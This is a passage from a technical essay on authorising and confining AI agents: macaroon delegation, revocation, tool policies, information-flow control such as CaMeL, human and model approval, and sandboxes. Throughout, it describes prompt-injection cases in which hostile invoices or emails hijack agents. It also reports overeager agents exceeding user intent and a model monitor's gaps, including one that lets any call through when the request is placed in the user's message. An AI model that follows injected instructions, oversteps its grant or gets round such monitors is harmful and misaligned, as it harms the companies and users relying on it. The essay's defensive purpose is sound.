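Suppose the ledger issues the assistant a macaroon with two caveats: *c*₁, "the operation is adding an entry", and *c*₂, "the time is before 18:00 today". The assistant receives *id*, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *s*₂. When invoice 4071 arrives, it starts a sub-agent to enter it and adds two caveats of its own, *c*₃, "the invoice number is 4071", and *c*₄, "the time is before 10:15 today". It computes

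*s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, *c*₃)

*s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, *c*₄)

and gives the sub-agent *id*, the four caveats and *s*₄. It doesn't have to contact the ledger to do this.

When the sub-agent submits its entry, the ledger recomputes the whole chain from *K* and compares the result with *s*₄. It also checks that the request satisfies every caveat. There are now two time limits and both must hold, so the earlier one applies.

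Suppose a hostile invoice hijacks the sub-agent, which then tries to get rid of the 10:15 limit. A macaroon without *c*₄ would have to end in *s*₃. The sub-agent has only *s*₄, and it can't work backwards from the output of HMAC to the key. To remove the invoice number and keep the time limit, it would need HMAC(*s*₂, *c*₄), and it doesn't have *s*₂. Changing 4071 to 4072 fails for the same reason. The sub-agent can use *s*₄ as a key to add another caveat, but a new one that reads "any invoice" wouldn't cancel the old one. Its authority is therefore

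*A*(2) = *A*(1) ∩ {requests that satisfy *c*₃ and *c*₄},

which is always a subset of *A*(1).

This protection depends on keeping *s*₂ and *s*₃ away from the sub-agent. It fails if the two agents share memory, or if the assistant pastes its own macaroon into the sub-agent's instructions. It's safer for the harness to derive the narrower macaroon and attach it to the sub-agent's calls, so that neither model handles the values.

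Macaroons are also fast. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA public-key signature took 458. But only the ledger can verify its own macaroons, because verification requires *K* and anyone with *K* could issue unrestricted ones. A basic macaroon is also a bearer credential, so it still needs to be bound to its holder, and it lists restrictions without recording which agent added them. Token exchange, by contrast, requires a call to the authorization server at each handover, but the server can then refuse the request and record the parties.

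### Testing delegation against a hijacked model

In *Delegation Without Trust*, their August 2026 study, Dantuluri and Sundi consider four adversaries. One turns an agent into a confused deputy. Another steals a token and replays it from elsewhere. A third uses injected text to make an agent acquire or use permissions beyond its task, and the fourth controls a sub-agent whose authority is too broad. From these they derive eight requirements:

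1. Every grant has a cryptographic trail back to a person.
2. Authority can only narrow at each handover.
3. A token works only for the agent it was meant for.
4. Credentials expire quickly.
5. Keys and secrets rotate automatically.
6. Revocation reaches every enforcement point promptly.
7. A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain of delegation.
8. Infrastructure outside the model makes the access decisions.

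Dantuluri and Sundi then looked at what three popular agent frameworks and the MCP authorization specification provide by default.

| Framework | How they examined it | What it provides by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran a real workflow, with a script in place of the model | None of the eight |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code that executes tools | None of the eight |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code that executes tools | None of the eight |
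| MCP authorization | Analysed the July 2026 specification | Short-lived credentials, and five others in part |

MCP has no rule for narrowing authority at each handover and no audit log. It partly counters token replay, because a token issued for one server doesn't work at another, but it doesn't defend against the other three adversaries.

Only the LangGraph result comes from running code. Replacing the model with a script was reasonable in that test, which asked whether the framework would stop a forbidden call, whatever prompted it. Inspecting code can show that a safeguard is missing by default, but not how well developers protect the systems they build on a framework. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which reached the same conclusion about LangGraph's defaults. MCP practice may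 be worse than the specification suggests. In a survey they cite, more than 40% of 7,973 live remote servers offered tools with no authentication.

To meet the requirements, they wrote an authorization broker, about 160 lines of Python that sit between agents and tools. To delegate, an agent must ask the broker for a new token. The broker narrows the token's permissions, ties it to the receiving agent and sets it to expire soon. On every call, the broker checks the token's signature, holder, restrictions and revocation status without using a model. It stopped all four adversaries and 11 attacks on its own design, including attempts to remove a restriction and to use a token derived from a revoked one. It also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a language model call.

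This broker is the enforcement point that cut a compromised sub-agent's reach from 8,100 actions to a mean of 1.5 in Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks delegated in the simulation, so the result shows that the broker enforces a grant as written, not that real grants would be that small. The simulation used no live model and didn't connect to the four frameworks. Dantuluri and Sundi, whose employer sells a related product, haven't released the broker for others to test.

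In similar small, controlled tests, another system, *AGENTCAP* (2026), rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. It also blocked all three malicious calls in a prompt-injection scenario, whereas a baseline that limited only lifetime and call count let eight calls through before its budget ran out.

### Withdrawing authority

A grant ends when it expires or someone withdraws it. Expiry is dependable because each service can check the time limit against its own clock, but a hijacked agent keeps its access until the grant expires. Withdrawal can take effect at once, but only at services that have been notified. Companies can combine the two. Birgisson and colleagues describe macaroons that last only seconds, and caveats that require a fresh proof from another service. The ledger could require a recent confirmation that the manager's grant still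 stands, and these confirmations would stop after a withdrawal.

Token exchange makes authority harder to withdraw because it creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Revoking the assistant's token doesn't necessarily revoke the sub-agent's, unless the company has built that in. The new token may also expire later than the old one, so a series of exchanges can extend authority past the end of the original grant. A macaroon prevents this because its original time limit stays in the chain.

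Withdrawing delegated authority can disable too many agents or too few. Suppose the assistant and a purchasing agent both use one sub-agent to read scans, and this scan reader uses a translation agent. If the company withdraws the assistant's delegation to the scan reader, a system that shuts off everything downstream will disable both the scan reader and the translator, although the purchasing agent still needs them. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. Under-revocation is the opposite error. If the assistant were the scan reader's only source of authority and the translator belonged to another company, a system that searched only its own records would miss the translator.

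Liu and colleagues treat the delegations as a graph *G*. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents that some unbroken chain connects to a trusted starting point, then withdrawing delegation *e* should remove authority from exactly

reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*}).

These are the agents whose every chain ran through *e*. The system has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If the company cuts the scan reader off from both the assistant and the purchasing agent, but the system evaluates each withdrawal separately, it will find a surviving chain both times and wrongly leave the scan reader active.

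In 500 runs of LangGraph workflows, Liu and colleagues found 320 cases in which shutting off everything downstream would have disabled a shared agent that still had a valid delegation. Their rule kept the agent working in all 320. The runs repeat only 25 combinations of workflow and input, so they show that the problem occurs in working software but not how common it is. The rule assumes that any one valid delegation is enough, so a payment that needs two approvers would need a different rule.

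*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that stores only current permissions can't apply such a rule. Suppose an agent has scheduled a data export, and the organisation then revokes its grant to the agent above. The export must stop if the exporting agent's authority came only through that agent, but it may go ahead if the exporting agent also had a direct grant from the organisation. Before the revocation, the list of who may do what is the same in both cases.

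Choi and colleagues prove that, with *N* principals below the root of the graph, at least 2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2) different states can look identical in this way and still require different decisions later. For ten principals that is about 35 trillion states, but a database can easily store the 45 bits needed to tell them apart. A language model's summary of events is much less dependable. Four models that received only short extracts of the history answered at most 2 of 16 pairs of cases correctly. When they also received a trusted allow-or-deny decision, they got 15 or 16 right. The company should therefore keep the grant history in a database and let ordinary software compute the decision.

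Even a correct revocation can come too late to stop work already in a queue. Suppose the assistant queues an email to the finance director at 11:59, the mail service accepts it, and the manager shuts down the assistant at noon. The system confirms the cancellation, the server revokes the token and the assistant's process exits, but the email may still go out. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why none of these three signals is enough to rule that out.

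| Signal | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cancellation | A service accepted or attempted the request to cancel | Running work, sub-agents' tasks, messages in transit |
| Process exit | One process has ended | Remote tasks, queued jobs, credentials held elsewhere |
| Token revocation | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Derived tokens, cached permissions, work already accepted |

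Zhu and Wang propose putting a barrier at each service that can still produce an effect, to check whether the grant behind the action is still valid. In their small test suite, a scheduled action still ran when it was only cancelled, and when the grant was retired only at its source. It failed when the service also had a barrier. A barrier can't recall an email that has already arrived. If a service can't report what it has done, their protocol records the outcome as indeterminate rather than assuming a successful shutdown. This caution matters in practice because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a purchase may have gone through despite a timeout, and an agent that assumes it failed may buy the item twice.

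The details of a queued action can also change after someone approves it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from ChainIT about its own payment system, gives the example of a bank transfer whose destination account changed after the invoice was approved. The system ties each approval to a hash of the payer, payee, destination, amount and other details, so any material change requires a new approval.

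### Who chooses the scope

Macaroons, brokers and revocation all enforce a grant that someone has already written. Writing a good grant is hard because the permissions that services offer rarely match a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify which documents matter, who may receive them or when the task ends. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) considers the request "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". No fixed scope can express this, because the amount depends on the balance. The paper proposes that services accept the user's task as the authorization and allow only the calls needed to carry it out. That would remove much excess permission, but the system would have to work out correctly what a sentence permits.

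A main agent could choose the scopes of its sub-agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to do this, and describes a case in which the model splits a land-boundary review among an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. The trained model gave each analyst narrower access to tools and files than the untrained model did, and the team still completed the task. This is one illustrative case, and the method leaves the decision with a component that an attacker may control. If the invoice assistant reads a hostile invoice before it writes the caveats, the invoice can influence them. Attenuation prevents the assistant from granting more authority than it has, but the assistant may still grant all of it to the sub-agent.

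Written limits also help models that check permissions. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested such models on 143 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Every model missed fewer of these actions when given an explicit statement of the scope. But the statements came from the benchmark's reference answers, so they were always complete. The study didn't test incomplete or incorrect statements, or attackers who adapt to the checker. In a company, someone would have to write the statements and keep them up to date. South and colleagues want the user to review each policy, but they warn that people who face frequent requests start approving them without reading.

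When nobody keeps the grant up to date, an agent can exceed its assignment even when nobody attacks it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that share systems under a written division of work. In this setting, a violation is a state-changing action that the platform permits but the agent's assignment doesn't cover. This gap between permissions and assignments is normal, because administrators change permissions slowly while assignments can change by the hour. A macaroon for a single invoice leaves a much smaller gap than a permission to add any entry all day.

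Even with no gap, a hijacked sub-agent allowed only to enter invoice 4071 before 10:15 could still enter a false total. The macaroon would be valid and every caveat would hold. A check on the call's arguments could reject an absurd amount, but not a plausible false one.

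## Limiting which tools an agent may call, and how

Whatever credential an agent holds, an enforcement point must check each of its tool calls against a set of rules, called a tool policy. The rules can refer to the tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. A policy can be as coarse as withholding a tool entirely or as fine as checking where a single argument came from. Finer rules prevent more misuse, but they are harder to write and more likely to interfere with legitimate work.

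### From tool names to arguments

The simplest way to limit an agent is to leave a tool out. If the invoice assistant has no way to delete mail, nothing it reads can make it delete any. A developer can also supply a weaker version of a tool, such as a ledger connection that can read but not write. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. But a read-only agent can still leak what it reads if it has a way to send data out.

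An allow list names the tools an agent may call, and a deny list names those it may not. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Ajar* why filtering by tool name alone is too coarse, using a task from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes standing order 7 to 1,200, but the notice also contains a planted instruction to use the same tool to redirect standing order 6 to an attacker's account. A list of tool names can only be set to allow both calls or block both.

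To measure how much unneeded authority a defence leaves open, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 test calls from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and asked each defence whether it would allow them. They define leakage as

leakage = (total weight of the unneeded calls the defence allows) ÷ (total weight of all unneeded calls).

Each call is weighted from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that moves money or affects other people. A defence that allows everything scores 1. An allow list with exactly the right tool names for each task scored 0.355 and would have permitted every call needed for 99 of 609 attacks. A list with exactly the right arguments scored 0.002 and would have permitted every call needed for one attack. Nobody could write that second list in practice, because it came from the benchmark's own answers. Still, the two scores suggest that restricting tool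 names can remove about two-thirds of the excess authority, and restricting arguments can remove most of the rest.

Developers often have to add checks on a tool call's arguments themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent receives but by default don't authorise each call.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a policy can also allow a tool only when the current step needs it, and can limit how much of the tool's output reaches the model. The ledger could return "entry saved" instead of the supplier's whole account, so a hijacked assistant would have less to leak. Budgets limit how often an agent may do something, or how much it may spend in total. Rules over sequences allow or block a call based on earlier calls.

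### A policy for the invoice assistant

The assistant has one narrow job, so a person can write its whole policy:

```
refuse any call that no rule allows
check "forbid" rules before "allow" rules

allow read_message
    if the mailbox is "invoices"

forbid add_entry
    if the ledger already has this supplier and invoice number

allow add_entry
    if the ledger is "purchases"
    and the supplier is on the approved list
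    and the amount is above 0 and at most 10,000
    and the assistant has read the cited message today
    and today's entries, including this one, total at most 60,000

allow send_mail
    if the only recipient is the finance director
    and there are no attachments
    and the assistant has sent no other mail today
```

Suppose the assistant reads message 88 from a supplier called Harlow Paper and asks to add invoice 4071, for 1,400, to the purchases ledger, citing that message. The checker starts with the forbid rule, which doesn't apply because the ledger has no invoice 4071 from Harlow Paper. It then goes through the conditions for adding an entry. Harlow Paper is an approved supplier, the amount is within the limit, the assistant has read message 88, and the new entry raises the day's total from 22,300 to 23,700. Every condition holds, so the checker allows the call.

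The next message contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant asks to email the day's invoices to an outside address. The call doesn't meet the first condition of the rule for sending mail. No other rule allows the call, so the checker refuses it and returns the reason, which lets the assistant carry on. The checker doesn't have to determine whether an attack, a misreading or a bug caused the request.

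The policy also sets a known limit on the damage a hijacked assistant can do. The assistant can enter at most 60,000 in false invoices a day, all from approved suppliers, and send one misleading summary. The drawback is that a person has to enter a genuine invoice for 12,000.

The checker must keep the running total and the list of read messages itself, because a hijacked model could misreport them. The rules must also reach the service that acts on them intact. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that records the approved recipient correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail without restricting the recipient. The mail service can validate that credential correctly and still deliver to the wrong person.

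### Who writes the rules

A general assistant can't rely on one fixed policy, because the same action may be right in one task and wrong in another. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) reports a test in which an agent that a fixed rule barred from changing anything completed none of 20 office tasks.

The Conseca system has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has chosen to trust, such as user names, email addresses and file names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, so an attacker can't use those to influence the policy. Ordinary code then enforces the policy's rules, each of which comes with a human-readable reason. For a request to answer urgent work emails, Conseca allowed emails from the user to company addresses if the subject line contained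 "urgent", and forbade deleting mail because the task didn't involve deletion.

With Conseca the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 with no policy and 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the agent to forward security reports. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. The test was small and used an older model. The sample policy also shows why generated rules are risky. Its pattern for recipients only requires the company's domain to appear somewhere in the address, so a longer address at a different domain could pass.

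Conseca can't write a precise policy for "do what my manager's email asks", because it mustn't read the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles such tasks by updating the policy as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so a model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model proposes limiting posts to that account. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which may fool the model into proposing a rule that permits it.

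Progent therefore doesn't leave the decision to the model. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, tests whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If a new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't, the change only narrows the agent's authority and takes effect at once. If it would allow even one new call, someone has to approve it. Only 6% of updates in Shi and colleagues' tests were expansions of this kind.

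Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. But in that run the system approved every policy expansion automatically, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the improvement came from the policies the model wrote. With a policy written from the user's request and never updated, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none succeeded. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken. Sharma and colleagues couldn't repeat the comparison in 2026 because one of AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer worked on their agent, even without a defence. They found that Progent left 34 of 609 attacks open. In the rent task, it would have let the agent set the rent to 0.01.

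Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. Finding the smallest set of scopes for a task is harder than it looks, because several scopes may permit the same operation. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations have more than one route. MiniScope takes the agent's plan and chooses scopes to

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, so that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call.

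Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost is the number of operations the scope allows. The user then sees a permission request like those on a phone and can allow it once, allow it for this session, always allow it or refuse.

The calculation added 1–6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the scopes, and the models did worse. GPT-5's choices allowed 3–12% more operations than necessary on average, and the weakest open model's allowed more than twice as many in tasks that spanned several applications. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues applied MiniScope to real products and found six connectors that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 operations, although its advertised read-only functions needed 32.

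MiniScope limits an agent's scopes but not the arguments of its calls, so an agent that may send mail can send it to anyone. The set of scopes it selects also depends on how it scores them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether the best set is unique. One scope might allow reading every calendar, while another allows reading and editing a single calendar. Neither contains the other, and the user may not want the one that allows fewer operations. The agent's plan may also require more access than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions, and ask for more only if it finds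 none.

A system can also learn from the user's past choices. Sharma and colleagues tested one called Permission Assistant, which predicts whether the user would allow a call. Without a history, it left 25 of 609 attacks open. With one, it left 4, the fewest of any defence in the study, but it also permitted fewer of the calls that tasks needed (88%, down from 96%). The history came from the benchmark's correct answers, whereas a real user's history would also include everything they had approved without reading.

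*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites evidence that models asked to infer permissions leave out some that the task needs and grant others that it doesn't. Making the model stricter or more lenient won't fix both problems. It makes sense for people to set an outer limit and let a model narrow it for each task, so that the model's mistakes can't grant permissions beyond that limit. Progent supports this with fixed policies that generated ones can't override. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, combines a ceiling for each job role with permissions based on the task and bans on certain combinations.

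### Confused deputies that stay within their permissions

Even a well-written policy may not stop a confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler, because whoever chooses the target of an action doesn't need authority over it. For example, if a supplier's email provides the name and amount for a ledger entry, a check that the assistant may add an entry for Harlow Paper succeeds regardless of who wanted the entry or why.

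Removing the assistant's excess permissions reduces the damage but doesn't resolve the confusion, because the attacker uses a permission the assistant needs. The classic remedy is to require whoever names the target to also supply the authority to act on it. Hardy's compiler would then have used the user's permission to write the debugging file and its own only to write the statistics. Similarly, the company can have the ledger tool take the supplier's identity from the mail system's record of the verified sender rather than from the model. An email from Harlow Paper could then create entries only for Harlow Paper, so a dishonest supplier couldn't enter a false bill in a competitor's name, though it could still inflate its own.

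Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its grant from information that would extend the grant. If an agent may send a report to a partner's contact, it can use a trusted directory to find that the contact is Alice. But if a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would add a new recipient, which the document has no authority to approve. Restricting the document to a yes-or-no answer doesn't help, since a single "yes" to "is this approved for release?" can cause the agent to send confidential data out of the company.

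To apply these rules, the checker needs information on where each argument came from, which a tool's name and a list of values don't provide.

### When permitted calls combine into a leak

Checking calls one at a time also misses harm caused by a combination of calls. Suppose the company lets the assistant email suppliers about errors in their invoices. The assistant reads an invoice from Harlow Paper that shows a negotiated discount, then emails a rival supplier to ask about a missing order number. The policy permits both calls, but if the email includes Harlow Paper's prices, the assistant has leaked them to a competitor.

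A sequence rule could forbid the assistant from writing to one supplier after reading another's invoice. But the rule tracks only which calls the assistant made, not which data moved between them, so it would stop the assistant from sending any useful questions after the first few messages of the day.

Information-flow control tracks the data. It attaches labels to each piece of information and carries them along as programs use it. One label can record who may read a value, and another where it came from. If a value *v* combines *x* and *y*, then

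readers(*v*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

sources(*v*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*).

Suppose only the company and Harlow Paper may read Harlow Paper's invoice, and only the company and the rival may read the rival's. The company is the only permitted reader of a question that draws on both invoices, so the checker blocks the agent from sending it to the rival. The agent can send the rival a question that draws only on the rival's invoice. The source label also helps against confused deputies, because a rule can forbid taking a recipient's address from an incoming email.

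Language models make this difficult because any part of what they read may influence any part of the answer, so a cautious system has to give every answer the labels of everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion. Soon every value has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish one value from another.

### How CaMeL keeps the labels apart

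CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, avoids this by splitting the agent in two. It builds on Simon Willison's dual-model design, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains with the example of finding an email address in a document. A planning model has tools but never receives untrusted text. When it needs the address, it calls a quarantined model, which can read the document but has no tools. The answer goes into a variable, which the planner can pass to the mail tool without reading it.

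In CaMeL, the planner writes a short program from the user's request. For the invoice assistant, it might look like this:

```
message = read_message(mailbox: "invoices", next unread)
total   = ask_reader("What is the total?", message)
add_entry("purchases", verified sender of message, total)
send_mail(finance director, "Entered: " + total)
```

A separate program, the interpreter, runs these lines one by one. It labels the message as coming from the supplier when it arrives, and gives the total the same label because the reader worked it out from that message. Before making the ledger entry or sending the email, it checks the labels against the company's policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the split between models protects the sequence of steps from one kind of attack, while the labels protect the data from another.

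A hostile invoice can make the reading model return a false total, but it can't add a fifth line to the program, because the planner finished writing the program before the message was opened. It also can't remove a label, because the interpreter sets the labels and neither model can change them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a small agent that handles private notes and a public email. In that agent, an answer based on any private input is private, and every attempt to send one fails, however the reading model behaves.

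The labels still need care, because an email can reveal information that its text doesn't mention. If a program emails the rival only when Harlow Paper's price is lower, the email's arrival reveals something about the price. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that a group of agents can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each one, because an injection that reaches one agent may influence the steps another takes.

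### What flow control costs

Sharma and colleagues ran the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with and without each defence. Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or made the decisions in these runs. The agents doing the tasks weren't all the same, so each result is best compared with its own baseline.

| Defence | Basis of its decisions | Attacks left open (of 609) | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
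|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Rules on tools and arguments | 34 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Permission Assistant, no history | A model's prediction for each call | 25 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Labels on data | 16 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| AC4A | Permissions written once per task | 46 | 85.6% | 50.5% |

CaMeL left the fewest attacks open of these four but lost more than a fifth of the tasks. With Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, its completion rate fell only from 77.3% to 73.2%. In the rent task, CaMeL refused even the correct update, presumably because the new amount came from a file that outsiders could write to. The invoice assistant would probably have the same problem, because its job is to copy amounts from outsiders' documents. The company would then have to make an explicit exception for totals, which could let a false total through.

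Refusing a single needed call can ruin a whole task. If a task needs five calls and a defence has an independent 95% chance of allowing each one, it allows all five only 77% of the time. CaMeL allowed 70% of the calls that a typical task needed, but it allowed every needed call in only 37 of 92 tasks.

Other tests show similar drops in task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With flow control off, only four attacks still succeeded against *SPA* (2026), which plans first and then checks the flows. Turning flow control on stopped those four but lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%.

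Newer work tries to recover the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues built a system that always enforces its labels, yet its completion rate matches that of CaMeL without checks, within the margin of error. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, and the system's security proofs are machine-checked. When *APPA* (2026) blocks a call, it looks for a permitted way to continue instead of abandoning the task. It completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs on a public benchmark and a set of company workflows.

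*Sightline* (2026) removes labels that a call picked up from inputs that didn't influence it. It removed more labels than any of seven alternatives and let no attack through in its test, but it relies on an estimate of influence and offers no proof. The company could also divide the work differently among its agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the loss, since the other agents are then under fewer restrictions. If one agent read invoices and another wrote to suppliers, the second would never need to see Harlow Paper's prices.

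### Approval by people

Many products prompt a person to approve or reject calls that the rules neither allow nor block. Zhu and colleagues found that some do this before every call, some only before risky calls, and some only once, when the user connects an account.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic concluded that people paid less attention the more prompts they saw, an effect called approval fatigue. The 93% figure alone can't establish this, because most requests were probably harmless and a careful user might have approved just as many. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to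 watching for signs that the agent had gone off course. Those signs get harder to spot as agents write longer commands and work in groups.

Asking users to approve several related operations at once can reduce fatigue. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation on between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. One simulated user saw a quarter as many prompts as with separate approval for each operation. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show whether people would read the prompts. Grouping also means that a single careless click approves more operations.

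For the invoice assistant, the company could prompt the manager only for exceptions, such as an invoice above 10,000. The prompt should show the supplier and amount from the actual tool call, next to the original document. If it showed only the assistant's explanation, someone who had hijacked the assistant could write the text the manager relies on.

### Approval by models

Anthropic later added auto mode to Claude Code, in which a model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look risky. The reviewer catches about 83% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

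Over 100 overeager actions, an average of 17 would therefore go ahead. If the reviewer's mistakes were independent, the chance of catching all 100 would be

0.83¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000008,

or about one in 120 million. After only four such actions, the chance that at least one had got through would already be 1 − 0.83⁴ ≈ 53%. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because an agent that repeats an action is likely to get the same verdict. That would make a clean record less improbable, but the average would still be 17.

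False alarms also matter because harmless actions are much more common than overeager ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are overeager. The reviewer would block about 83 of those and about 40 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so roughly a third of its blocks would be mistakes. Dealing with those mistakes is still much less work than approving thousands of prompts by hand. Whether the 17 missed overeager actions are acceptable depends on what the agent can reach. Anthropic recommends auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

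Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode reduced task completion by only 3.4 percentage points but left 74 of 581 attacks possible. Its leakage was 0.30, close to that of a plain list of tool names, partly because auto mode is meant to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It therefore allows many unnecessary but harmless calls. More seriously, auto mode allowed every call they tried when they put the request for it in the user's own message, so it may offer little protection to a deceived user.

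Models also give inconsistent answers. All five defences that Sharma and colleagues tested use a model, either to write a policy or to judge each call. When given identical input, the defences repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts. If a model writes the policy once, a person can at least read it before the agent starts work.

### Shells and tools that change

Tool policies depend on each tool doing something specific. A shell can do almost anything, so a rule that limits the mail tool to one recipient achieves little if the agent can also open a shell and run another mail program. Blocking dangerous-looking commands doesn't solve this, because there are usually many ways to write a command with the same effect.

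*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies and must take every entry from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer supplies a safe function for adding entries, but if the agent can run any code, it can skip that function and write an invented entry straight into the file. If it can't run code, it can't sort or filter its results by program, so the model has to inspect them one at a time.

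They have the agent write programs in Haskell, whose types show what effects a program can have. Only the database function can produce an entry of the type "trusted", and the function that writes to the file accepts nothing else. Before a program runs, a checker rejects it if it tries to write anything else to the file. This approach completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL, but the agent and the software around it must use the same language. An ordinary shell has to be confined by the operating system instead. The invoice assistant doesn't need a shell, so the company should leave it out.

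A tool can also change after someone has approved it. Anthropic notes that a company can read the code of a tool on its own machines and pin the version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time. Suppose the ledger's provider starts sending each entry to an outside analytics firm. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so calls to it still pass every rule in the assistant's policy, even though each call now discloses a supplier's prices to that firm.

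Some systems have providers sign each version of a tool's description, so that a client can detect a changed description, but not a change in the tool's behaviour that leaves the description the same. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool also come with a statement of what it may read, send and change, which a checker could compare with the policy. The statement would need updating whenever the tool changed, and the checker would miss any effect it left out. Anthropic advises treating remote tools from outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and trying them on invented data first. A company using such a tool could repeat the trial from time to time with made-up invoices, but the provider could still change the tool between trials.

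## Running the agent's code in a sandbox

The invoice assistant can do its job without a shell, but many agents can't. Suppose the company sets up another agent to reconcile suppliers' monthly statements with the ledger. The statements arrive as spreadsheets in dozens of layouts, so the agent writes a short program for each layout and runs it. Checking those programs against a tool policy won't reliably show what they will do, so the company also needs a sandbox.

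### What a kernel does

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the computer's hardware and shares it among programs. A program can do arithmetic in its own memory without the kernel's help. To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, it has to send the kernel a request called a system call. The kernel checks whether the program has permission and, if so, carries out the operation.

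The kernel is a good place to enforce a sandbox's rules because the agent's programs can't open a file or a network connection without making a system call to it. But the kernel also controls the whole machine, and like any large program it has flaws. Code that exploits one of them can take over that control and ignore the rules. If the sandbox shares its kernel with the rest of the computer, a single flaw can expose everything on the machine. Giving the sandbox its own kernel limits the exposure to the sandbox unless the attacker finds another way out.

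### Four kinds of sandbox

| Kind | Examples | What the code inside can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Seatbelt, bubblewrap, seccomp | The host computer's kernel, plus whatever files and addresses the rules allow |
| Container | Docker | The host's kernel, the container's own files and any folders shared with it |
| User-space kernel | gVisor | A substitute kernel, which has limited access to the real one |
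| Virtual machine | Firecracker, Apple's Virtualization framework | Its own kernel, some simulated devices and any folders shared with it |

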